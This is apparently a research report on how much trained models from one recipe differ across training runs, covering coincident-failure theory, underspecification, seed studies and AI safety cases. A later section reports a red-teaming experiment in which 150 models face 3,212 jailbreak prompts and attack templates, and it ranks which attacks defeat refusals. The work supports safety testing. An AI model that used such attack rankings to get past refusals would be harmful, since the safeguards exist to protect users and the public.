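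Let v(x) be 1 if a particular program fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and let Q be the distribution of inputs in use. The program's failure rate is ∫v(x)dQ, the average of v(x) over those inputs. Let θ(x) be the share of programs in the population that fail on x. The population's average failure rate is ∫θ(x)dQ. Eckhardt and Lee compare the program's failure rate to the reliability of one hardware device, and the population's average to the reliability of that type of device. They say that engineers want to know how reliable their own device is but usually have to predict this from tests on similar devices.

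Now suppose that two teams work without any contact. On a given input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x))

Independent failures would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if a randomly chosen program is equally likely to fail on every input that occurs in use. If some of those inputs are harder than others, separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts. An example with two equally common inputs shows the size of the effect.

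| Input | Share of programs that fail, θ(x) | Chance that two versions both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 19% | 3.61% |
| Average | 10% | 1.81% |

If the versions failed independently, the chance that two both fail would be 10% × 10%, or 1%. The teams did not influence each other, but they faced the same hard input. If the first version fails, there is a 95% chance that the input was the hard one, so the second version's chance of failure is 18.1% rather than 10%. A majority vote among three versions fails 4.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% under independence. The gap can be much wider when failures are rare. In one distribution that Eckhardt and Lee made up for illustration, 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program. Reducing the system's failure rate below one in a billion then takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

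These probabilities are averages over the population of programs. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair would not refute the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses would not show that a coin is biased.

Real programs behaved much as the model predicts. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) ran 27 versions of one program on a million random inputs. In the data, which Lee and Eckhardt later analyzed, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If all 27 had failed independently at their average rate of 0.07%, this would have happened about 170 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Three-version systems formed from the 27 would fail about 19 times less often than single versions, but 25 times more often than the independence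 formula predicts.

*The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions* (Lee and Eckhardt, 1987) reports an average failure rate of 0.000700 for these 27 programs, with a standard error of 0.000006. Lee and Eckhardt warn that this precision does not extend to predictions about a population of programmers. For variation between repeated exercises with new programmers, they give a figure of 0.006, a thousand times larger. This figure is crude, because they calculate it from how the share of the 27 programs that fail varies from input to input, and not from how the programs differ from one another. The warning holds regardless, because testing on a million inputs gives a precise failure rate for these 27 programs but does not increase the number of programs sampled.

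For trained models, θ(x) becomes the share of a recipe's training runs that fail on prompt x. If θ(x) is 0 or 1, every run gives the same result on that prompt, so it doesn't matter which one is tested. The variance between runs on a single prompt is θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), which is greatest when half of them fail.

Littlewood and Miller show in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that inputs and programs play interchangeable roles in this model. The same formula therefore applies when one randomly chosen program receives two inputs, except that the variance is across the programs' failure rates. In the earlier example, only the tenth of ten models ever fails, and it fails on 3% of prompts, so the average failure rate is 0.3%. If failures were independent, the chance that a randomly chosen model fails on both of two prompts would be 0.3% squared, or 0.0009%. The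 true chance is one tenth of 3% squared, or 0.009%, which is ten times as high. So 1,000 answers from one model are not 1,000 independent observations of its training recipe.

### Changes to the recipe

A recipe defines a population of runs only while it stays fixed. Even a deliberate attempt to repeat a recipe can change it. Sellam and colleagues followed BERT's published code and procedure, but the exact training text was unavailable, so they used a more recent collection. They also trained on full-length passages throughout, whereas the original training used short ones for the first 90%.

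On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all of them at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and it did worse than they did on a set of reading-comprehension questions. If the original were exchangeable with the new models, it would have a 1 in 26 chance of coming first on any given task. With ten sets of test scores, one extreme result could easily be luck. Sellam and colleagues think both chance and the changes in training may have contributed.

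Developers of commercial models change their recipes to make the next model better. If the recipe is defined narrowly, as exactly this text, code and settings, the population is clear, but the developer may never train another model from it. A broad definition, such as "the way this company trains models," includes the next model, but the company has few past models, and each differs from the last by design. Treating them as random draws would resemble the handbook's example of three batches followed by five more a year later, except that the process is known to have changed in between.

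Deming prefers to plot results in sequence before calculating their mean and standard deviation, because interchanging any two results leaves both statistics unchanged, so they don't preserve the order in which the results arrived. A developer with failure rates from eight successive models should look for a trend before computing a tolerance bound, since a trend would show that the rates are not exchangeable.

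### Aviation guidance and AI safety cases

EASA asks for evidence about both the trained model and the training procedure. An applicant has to measure the model's performance on test data and check that its output stays stable under small disturbances to the input, such as sensor noise. An applicant using supervised learning (training on labeled examples) also "should provide evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process." The suggested methods include cross-validation and resampling, which suit this purpose because they describe average behavior over training sets better than they describe one model. Under a separate objective, the applicant has to analyze how stable the learning algorithm is when the training data change. Applicants may also consider random initialization, the source of variation that Sellam and colleagues studied.

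Neither objective sets a number of training runs or limits how much the runs may differ, so an applicant could meet both without computing anything like a basis value for future runs. EASA has since begun to write binding rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply its general framework to the separate fields of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving toward such requirements.

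Safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly make claims about the finished model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the research on safety cases for frontier AI and found that they typically justify a system after its development, on the grounds that it does not display dangerous capabilities. They object that established safety engineering also argues from how a system was designed and built. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because test aircraft did not crash.

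The omission is not a statistical mistake for a bound on the tested weights, because two models with the same failure rate on the same prompts are equally reliable on those prompts, however their developers made them. The omission becomes a mistake if a developer applies the same argument to a successor model.

Evidence about development also matters when the required failure rate is too low to test. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as justifying a claim that harmful failures are rare, for example no more than one in a million demands. By the calculation that gave 0.3% for 1,000 prompts, that claim would take about three million prompts without a failure. The limit for the most critical conventional systems is nearer one in a billion, which would take about three billion. Engineers reach such figures by combining tests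 with a nearly complete understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They would rather surround a model with simpler guards and diverse backups that monitor it in use. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, how much a backup helps depends on how often it fails on the same inputs as the model.

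## Why differences between training runs matter when only one model is used

The developer has no results from the released model on prompts unlike the tested ones, so the fixed-weights argument does not cover them. Other training runs of the same recipe can show how differently a model with the same test scores might have behaved on those prompts.

### Underspecified recipes

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, but the developer sets them aside for testing. If P is the distribution that supplies both, the risk of a model f is its average loss on new cases from P:

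R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the correct output, and ℓ is the loss. F* is the set of models that the recipe could return with nearly equal, near-optimal risk. A held-out test can show that a model belongs to F*, but it cannot distinguish between the models in F*. This is a problem when those models behave differently on inputs from another distribution.

A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.10 a day. With β = 0.30 and D = 5, the epidemic peaks with 6% of the population infected at once. With β = 0.15 and D = 20, the early counts are the same, but the peak is 30%. The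 pair that the fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

Some failures have a different cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images. Every run of that recipe would therefore tend to produce a model that relies on the ink. By contrast, an underspecified recipe can produce models with and without a flaw that score equally well on held-out data, so whether a particular run avoids the flaw is partly luck.

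### Retraining with a different seed

Nobody can list all the members of F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They ran each training recipe several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores. They then compared the models on stress tests, which cover behavior that held-out data do not. They examined how much the stress-test scores varied and whether held-out scores predicted them. Where possible, they also checked whether the variation was more than noise.

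The table gives some of their results for image classifiers and for versions of BERT. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Model and task | Runs | Held-out score | Stress test | Stress-test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classifying photographs | 50 | 75.9% ± 0.1 | Accuracy on pixelated photographs | 19.7% ± 2.4 |
| BiT, classifying photographs | 30 | 86.2% ± 0.1 | Accuracy on photographs with altered contrast | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
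| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of ratings with the share of women in each job | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| BERT, working out what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation of answers with the share of women in each job | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The ResNet-50 runs started from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The BiT runs began from one pretrained checkpoint and differed only in the seed and starting weights used for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task. Of the four kinds of image damage reported, the table shows the one that produced the widest spread for each model. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

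The spread between runs was also modest on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, at 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT. To see whether these differences were real, the researchers compared them with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the runs. The variation on ordinary ImageNet photographs was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 and 0.47), but the variation on ObjectNet was not (p = 0.002 and below 0.001).

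For the language tasks, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. Held-out accuracy correlated only weakly with how far a model relied on gender stereotypes, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, as specimens from one batch do. Applying the batch formulas to the reported F statistics attributes roughly 25% to 30% of the variance in the models' gender correlations to differences between pretraining runs, though five runs give only a rough estimate. The researchers conclude that a stress-test result describes an individual checkpoint, and that claims about an architecture or learning algorithm require several seeds.

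The evidence from medical imaging is weaker. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more than chance would suggest on one of four skin types (p = 0.03), but with four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. The researchers describe the skin results as exploratory.

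In their last study, they trained a model to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three kinds of network unit, for 15 runs in total. The stress test changed the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, because both partly reflect hospital routine. Within each six-hour period of the day, the gap between the best and worst of the 15 runs grew from about 1.2 points on ordinary records to between 1.6 and 2.0 on altered ones. Much of that gap is between runs that use different kinds of unit, which this report treats as different recipes.

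Individual predictions give clearer evidence of the seed's effect. Two of the models differed only in their seed. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the evening and removed the extra laboratory tests, one model withdrew 1,700 warnings of kidney injury and the other withdrew 1,663. Only 646 of these warnings were the same, so the changes mostly affected different moments of care even though the totals were similar.

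### One hundred fine-tuned BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had earlier found a much larger effect in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs.

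McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on shared words and ignored grammar. In some pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Guessing would have scored 50% on these pairs, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

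The training sentences rarely penalized a model for relying on shared words, so a model could score about 84% on held-out pairs by using either grammar or shared words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 paper, describes a later analysis of the 100 models, which found that those using grammar and those relying on shared words occupied separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. The seed seems to have determined which kind of solution a run reached.

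These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, mostly classifiers. Later work found the same pattern in the pretraining of language models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of cities. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task using cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 best on the mixed questions, about as many as expected by chance.

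Yang and Park also fine-tuned Pythia models on questions that combine two separately learned facts. Pythia is a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of several sizes. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across runs with 160 million parameters (weights), and from 30% to 54% across runs with 410 million. They do not know whether such differences persist in much larger models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied safety training with 150 models and found that the pretraining run strongly affects which prompts defeat a model's refusals.

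Larger models may vary somewhat less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions first became more similar and then diverged. Only the larger models slowly converged again late in training. Convergence was weakest for infrequent tokens, so even large models may differ more on unusual text than their average similarity suggests.

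### The argument from untested behavior

These experiments support an argument for considering other training runs even when only one model will ever be used. It has three premises.

1. Passing the tests leaves some of a model's behavior undetermined.
2. Runs that pass equally well differ in that behavior.
3. Nothing the developer knows sets the released run apart from the others.

If all three are true, the spread among runs measures the developer's uncertainty about the released model's untested behavior.

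The first premise is hard to dispute for a language model, because no test covers every kind of prompt. The second has to be tested for each behavior. The standard deviation between runs was 17 points for BERT on swapped sentences but 0.2 points for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet.

The third premise is a judgment of exchangeability. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 101st BERT model with the same recipe, sees it score 84% on held-out pairs, and never tests it on swapped sentences. If the new model is exchangeable with the other 100, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking by accuracy on swapped sentences. A reasonable prediction for that accuracy is 19%, give or take 17 points. The true figure is already fixed because the model's weights are fixed, so the probability describes what the developer does not know. It would do the same for an engineer with an untested batch who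 has tested only other batches from the same factory.

Further information about the released run can weaken this premise. Held-out scores are usually a poor guide to stress-test performance. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the rank correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the same stress test was 0.07. A model's internal activity may be more informative. Yang and Park fitted a simple linear probe to each pretrained model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. The top tenth of runs by this measure included seven of the 15 best, compared with one or two expected by chance. A developer with such a measurement should compare the released run only with runs that have similar values. The premise also fails for any stress test that the developer used to choose which run to release.

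### Testing the released model directly

A developer who worries about swapped sentences can test the released model on them. With 1,000 sentence pairs, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points, far smaller than the 17-point spread among runs. After such a test, the other runs would add almost no information about that behavior. The same objection applies to measuring the spread among runs, since that also requires a test, and giving the test to the released model would take much less compute than retraining.

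This objection succeeds for any behavior that the developer can identify and grade. The argument still applies to other behaviors, and there is good reason to think there are many. D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between different stress tests, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another. They consider it a major challenge to design stress tests that cover possible failures well. If equally good runs differ widely on the stress tests that a developer has thought of, they probably differ on some that nobody has thought of. This extrapolates from known tests to unknown ones, and the spread on the known tests gives only a rough idea of the spread on others.

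Other runs have a second use that direct testing cannot replace. A developer who keeps the models from several runs can give them all a new input and compare their answers without knowing which is correct. Engineers call such a group a deep ensemble and treat disagreement within it as a sign of uncertainty. In the vision experiments, two BiT models disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but on 25.3% of ObjectNet photographs. Somebody without labels for the ObjectNet photographs could still have seen from this that the models were less reliable on them.

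### Noise from finite test sets

Scores can differ between runs even if the models are equally good, because a finite test may suit one model better than another by chance. To measure how much of the variation has this cause, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. The models averaged 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best score was 1.4 points above the worst.

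Jordan then split the test images in half. If some seeds produced better models, the runs that did well on one half should have done well on the other too. But the runs in the top quarter on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

The reason is that a model's errors on different images were almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. With θᵢ for the share of runs that fail on image i, independent errors alone would give the scores on n images a variance of Σθᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/n². Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance V to estimate the variance of the runs' true error rates over the whole distribution:

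σ² = n/(n − 1) × [V − Σθᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/n²]

The analysis of variance for batches makes a similar correction. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points if errors were independent. The observed figure is 0.149, which leaves a true standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The next table compares this with Jordan's estimates for other cases. The ImageNet rows come from 1,000 training runs, and each BERT row comes from 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

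| Model | Test data | Estimated true standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, full training | Same source as training data | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, stopped early | Same source as training data | 0.52 |
| ImageNet classifier | Same source as training data | 0.034 |
| ImageNet classifier | New photographs meant to match the originals | 0.071 |
| ImageNet classifier | ObjectNet | 0.179 |
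| ImageNet classifier | ImageNet-R, another shifted set | 0.181 |
| ImageNet classifier | Sketches | 0.257 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-Base | Same source as training data | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Same source as training data | 2.08 |

For a fully trained image classifier on familiar kinds of images, it hardly matters which run is tested. Testing one CIFAR-10 model on 10,000 fresh images would give a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, seven times the true spread between runs. A bound on average accuracy computed from one run would therefore apply nearly as well to another. Fine-tuning BERT-Large is an exception because it is unstable even on familiar data.

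Jordan's result weakens the argument from untested behavior less, because that argument already assumes that runs score alike on held-out data. On the three sets of images that differed most from the training data, the true standard deviation between runs was five to eight times as large as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was still at most about a quarter of a percentage point, so the argument implies little uncertainty about average accuracy on those sets. However, noise cannot explain the results of McCoy and colleagues, whose runs had an average accuracy of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors would produce that much variation only on a test of about five questions, and theirs was far longer.

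Models with the same average performance can also disagree on particular inputs. The CIFAR-10 models had almost the same true accuracy, yet only about a third classified the first of the two images correctly. After longer training, two models with different seeds disagreed on 5.2% of test images. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 produced almost as much disagreement. Someone who needs a correct answer to one specific input therefore has reason to care which run produced the model, even when the average failure rate is the same.

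Language models show a similar contrast between stable averages and variable behavior. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of 300-million-parameter models has a standard deviation of about 0.008 when both the initial weights and the data order change. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark performance of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly between seeds, while their ability to predict ordinary text was relatively stable. Some of the benchmark variation may be the kind of noise that Jordan's formula removes.

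### Flaws that every run shares

Agreement among runs does not show that they are right. The 100 BERT models varied widely in how badly they did on swapped sentences, but on some passive sentences they all scored between 0% and 4%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. These sentences required them to recognize, for example, that a student stopped by a doctor did not necessarily stop the doctor. All 100 models also gave the wrong answer to 526 of the 9,815 held-out pairs, although some of those pairs arguably had incorrect labels.

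With L(s) for the score of the run from seed s, as in the MultiBERTs study, the released model's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 has two parts:

1 − L(s) = (1 − E[L(S)]) + (E[L(S)] − L(s))

The released run's shortfall is the recipe's average shortfall plus the run's departure from that average. On passive sentences, the average shortfall was 99 percentage points, and the departure was typically about one. The spread among runs is informative only about the departure. If somebody grades the other runs on the behavior in question, their average also shows the recipe's average shortfall. If nobody has graded any run, a narrow spread is compatible with both excellent performance and complete failure.

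Disagreement between runs can be a misleading substitute for grading their answers. Jordan proves that two runs disagree exactly as often as one of them errs if, whenever 30% of a recipe's runs call an image a cat, 30% of such images really are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and class. But on ObjectNet, the BiT models disagreed on 25.3% of photographs and misclassified 48.0%, so using disagreement to estimate error would have missed almost half of the errors. Those models shared one pretraining run, which probably made them more alike, but there was also a gap for the ResNet-50 models, which shared no training. They disagreed on 50.9% of the photographs and misclassified 74.1%.

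*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble of closely correlated models gives narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on methods of estimating uncertainty, gives a synthetic example in which an ensemble has low estimated uncertainty in a region where every member has the same systematic error.

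Varying only the training seed misses some of the uncertainty, and how much it misses varies from case to case. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by random steps in training from uncertainty caused by the particular sample of training data. Ensembles that vary only the seed capture the first kind, which appeared to be the larger of the two in the paper's experiments. However, neither kind includes an error that the training recipe would make with any seed and any sample of data from the same source.

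Using a model from another developer may not avoid shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. Comparing models from different developers can therefore understate the uncertainty for the same reason as comparing seeds, even though more of what went into the models varies.

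Arbitrary choices within the recipe can matter as much as the seed. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, age, sex and body mass index. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the researchers grouped them into 129 clusters and randomly picked one variant per cluster for each model. The models predicted about equally well for British people, but their accuracy varied far more for others, and performance in the two groups was only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.135). A developer who kept one selection of variants and retrained with new seeds would have seen almost no variation, because a linear regression of this kind has a single best solution.

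## Seeds and training runs as the population

In the materials calculation, all specimens from a batch share a common shift. Pretraining and post-training could each produce a similar shift in language models. Every model that a developer builds on one pretraining run inherits that run's peculiarities, and every answer from the finished model also reflects its post-training. Separating the two effects requires a nested experiment, with several pretraining runs from one recipe and several post-training runs from each pretraining run. The sampling plan in the composites handbook has the same layout, with several batches and at least two panels from each.

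### An experiment with 150 models

Chang and colleagues ran such an experiment on refusals. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models with one billion parameters. It covers 25 recipes that differ only in their pretraining text, with three pretraining runs per recipe. They gave each of the 75 pretrained models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

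They then sent every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and collected 20 answers to each prompt. Another model judged which answers were refusals. A tested model's compliance rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not labeled as refusals.

To find out whether the same prompts defeat two models, the researchers correlated the models' compliance rates across prompts. Twenty answers measure a rate only roughly. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and this noise would keep even two identical models from correlating at 1. A correction devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman removes the effect:

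corrected r = r / √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. To estimate each one, the researchers correlated the rates from the model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers, then adjusted the correlation because each half had only ten answers per prompt.

The table gives the average corrected correlations. The last column shows, among prompts that one model fails in at least 90% of its answers, the share that the other model also fails at least that often.

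| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that also defeat the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173 (95% interval 0.167 to 0.179). Also changing the pretraining text lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

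These correlations understate the difference between runs, because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. The prompts include 1,212 that combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. When the researchers subtracted each model's estimated effects for the template and the request, the gap between pairs that share a run and pairs that share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

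A model's compliance rates are distinctive enough to reveal which run it came from. Chang and colleagues used one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and matched the other 75 models to these references by correlation. Every match was correct, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough for 98% accuracy. Identifying the recipe behind an unfamiliar pretraining run was much harder, and 24 of 50 answers were correct.

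The automatic judge is a weak point. Its labels gave an average compliance rate of 53%, while an audit of those labels gave 28%. The judge could inflate the correlation between two models from one run by making the same mistakes on their very similar answers. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same answers. The interval for the hand-labeled gap is wide (0.036 to 0.294) but excludes zero. The gap also persisted when the researchers replaced the safety data in the first stage of post-training, and it was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

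### Ranking attacks

Safety testers often want to know which attack works best. The best of the 91 templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs (interval 55% to 79%) with a new post-training seed, but in only 27% (19% to 35%) with a new pretraining run from the same recipe. Some of this instability is noise, since each template's success rate is based on 5 to 24 prompts, but that noise affects both figures.

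When one attack template clearly beats another, the order is more likely to hold across post-training seeds than across pretraining runs. If the lead is 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reverses 2.2% of the time on a second model from the same pretraining run, and 25.3% of the time on a model from another run of the same recipe. Even leads above 20 points reverse in 8.9% of comparisons between pretraining runs. A developer who patches the worst attacks found on one model has therefore learned only a little about which attacks will be worst for the next run.

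### How often a model complies

A correlation does not measure differences in level. If one model complied exactly ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their compliance rates would correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed each model's average compliance rate separately, and the recipe mattered much more for the averages than for the correlations.

| Source of variation in the average rate | Share of variance | 95% interval |
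|---|---|---|
| Recipe (pretraining text) | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

For a claim about one recipe, only the last two rows matter. Variance between pretraining runs makes up 32/(32 + 19), or about 63%, of their combined variance. By the composites handbook's planning rule, an unlimited number of post-training runs from one pretraining run would be equivalent to only 1/0.63, or about 1.6, independently trained models. These figures are rough because the intervals are wide. The share also depends on the behavior. The earlier estimate for gender stereotypes in BERT was 25% to 30%.

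Models trained with the same recipe vary enough to make comparisons based on one model per recipe unreliable. Estimating a recipe's average compliance rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about the same as the 3.5-point standard deviation among recipes. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Three pretraining runs with one post-training run each would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points.

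### Repeating a seed does not repeat the run

If the seed determined the outcome of pretraining, a developer could treat seed numbers as the population. Chang and colleagues tested whether it does by pretraining one of their models twice more from its original seed. The reruns started with the same weights as the original and trained on the same text in the same order. Both reruns used the same hardware and software, which differed from the original developer's. The researchers then post-trained each pretrained model with four seeds.

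| Pair of models from one recipe | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Separate runs with the same seed | 0.844 |
| Separate runs with different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed produced less than a fifth of the extra agreement that comes from sharing a run. Even that advantage was inconsistent, since on harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

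Two further runs took their initial weights from one seed and their data order from another. Models that shared only the initial weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only the data order. Those that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

The runs diverge because of hardware rounding differences. The researchers started three runs with identical seeds, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, by a few parts per million overall. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%, whether the runs used the same machine or separate machines of the same type. The differences kept growing over a full pretraining run, and at the end a rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

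Chang and colleagues suspect that the calculation of attention, the part of a model that relates the words of a text to one another, makes runs from the same seed differ, but they did not isolate the cause. They had not turned on settings that force a fixed order of addition. With such settings and identical machines, a seed might reproduce its run exactly, and counting seeds would then be the same as counting runs. Otherwise the unit is the run, and a second run from a seed already used provides nearly as much new information as a run from a new seed.

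This evidence comes from one seed of one recipe, and the study's models have at most one billion parameters. Compute is the main obstacle to larger tests. Each one-billion-parameter rerun took about 745 GPU-hours, and another group's ten seven-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 each.

### Why averages can be stable when answers are not

Most measures of general ability vary less between runs than refusals do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With two exceptions, runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

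Their individual answers were less consistent. To measure agreement between runs, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means identical answers. Kappa was near 0.7 early in training, perhaps because all the runs at first gave the same wrong answers. By the end of training it was about 0.5, which for questions with four equally popular options means giving the same answer 62.5% of the time.

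A small model shows how the two findings fit together. Let v(r, q) be the rate at which run r shows some behavior on prompt q, and split it into three parts:

v(r, q) = θ(q) + a(r) + d(r, q)

θ(q) is the recipe's average rate on the prompt. The term a(r) is a shift that the run applies to all prompts, like the batch effect b. The remainder d(r, q) is peculiar to one run and one prompt, and averages zero over the prompts. If these remainders are independent, the variance of a run's average over n prompts is

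σa² + σd²/n

The second term shrinks as the test gets longer, because a run that does unusually badly on some prompts does unusually well on others, and these differences tend to cancel. With a single prompt, nothing cancels, so the variance is σa² + σd².

If compliance rates in the refusal study have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across prompts, the correlation of 0.811 between models implies that a model's rate on a given prompt typically differs from its recipe's by √(1 − 0.811) × 35, or about 15 points. If these differences were independent, they would shift the average over 3,212 prompts by only about 0.3 points. The measured standard error of the average was 3.44 points. The average is therefore much steadier than rates on individual prompts, but the models must also differ by a shift common to all prompts or by differences that similar prompts share.

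One reason average ability varies so little between runs is that pretraining minimizes an average loss, so successful runs reach similar averages. Many different sets of errors can produce the same average, however, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* provides evidence that runs do make different errors. The paper averaged the outputs of models that differed only in their seed. Averaging would not help if the models all made the same errors, but by the paper's fitted curves, it lowers the loss from about 3.60 for one model with 300 million parameters to 3.34 for an unlimited number of them. That improvement is about 30 times the standard deviation in loss between single runs. These models were trained on a small amount of text repeated many times, which may have made their errors differ more than usual.

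Similar averages can even hide a difference in pretraining. To check their methods, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce OLMo 2 1B, a model published by the Allen Institute for AI. Their version's refusal rates were within three points of the original's on all seven sources of test prompts. Yet across individual harmful prompts, the two models correlated at only 0.811, while two of the researchers' own versions correlated at 0.933. Comparing the weights showed that the institute had started post-training from a different pretraining branch than the one named in the model's documentation.

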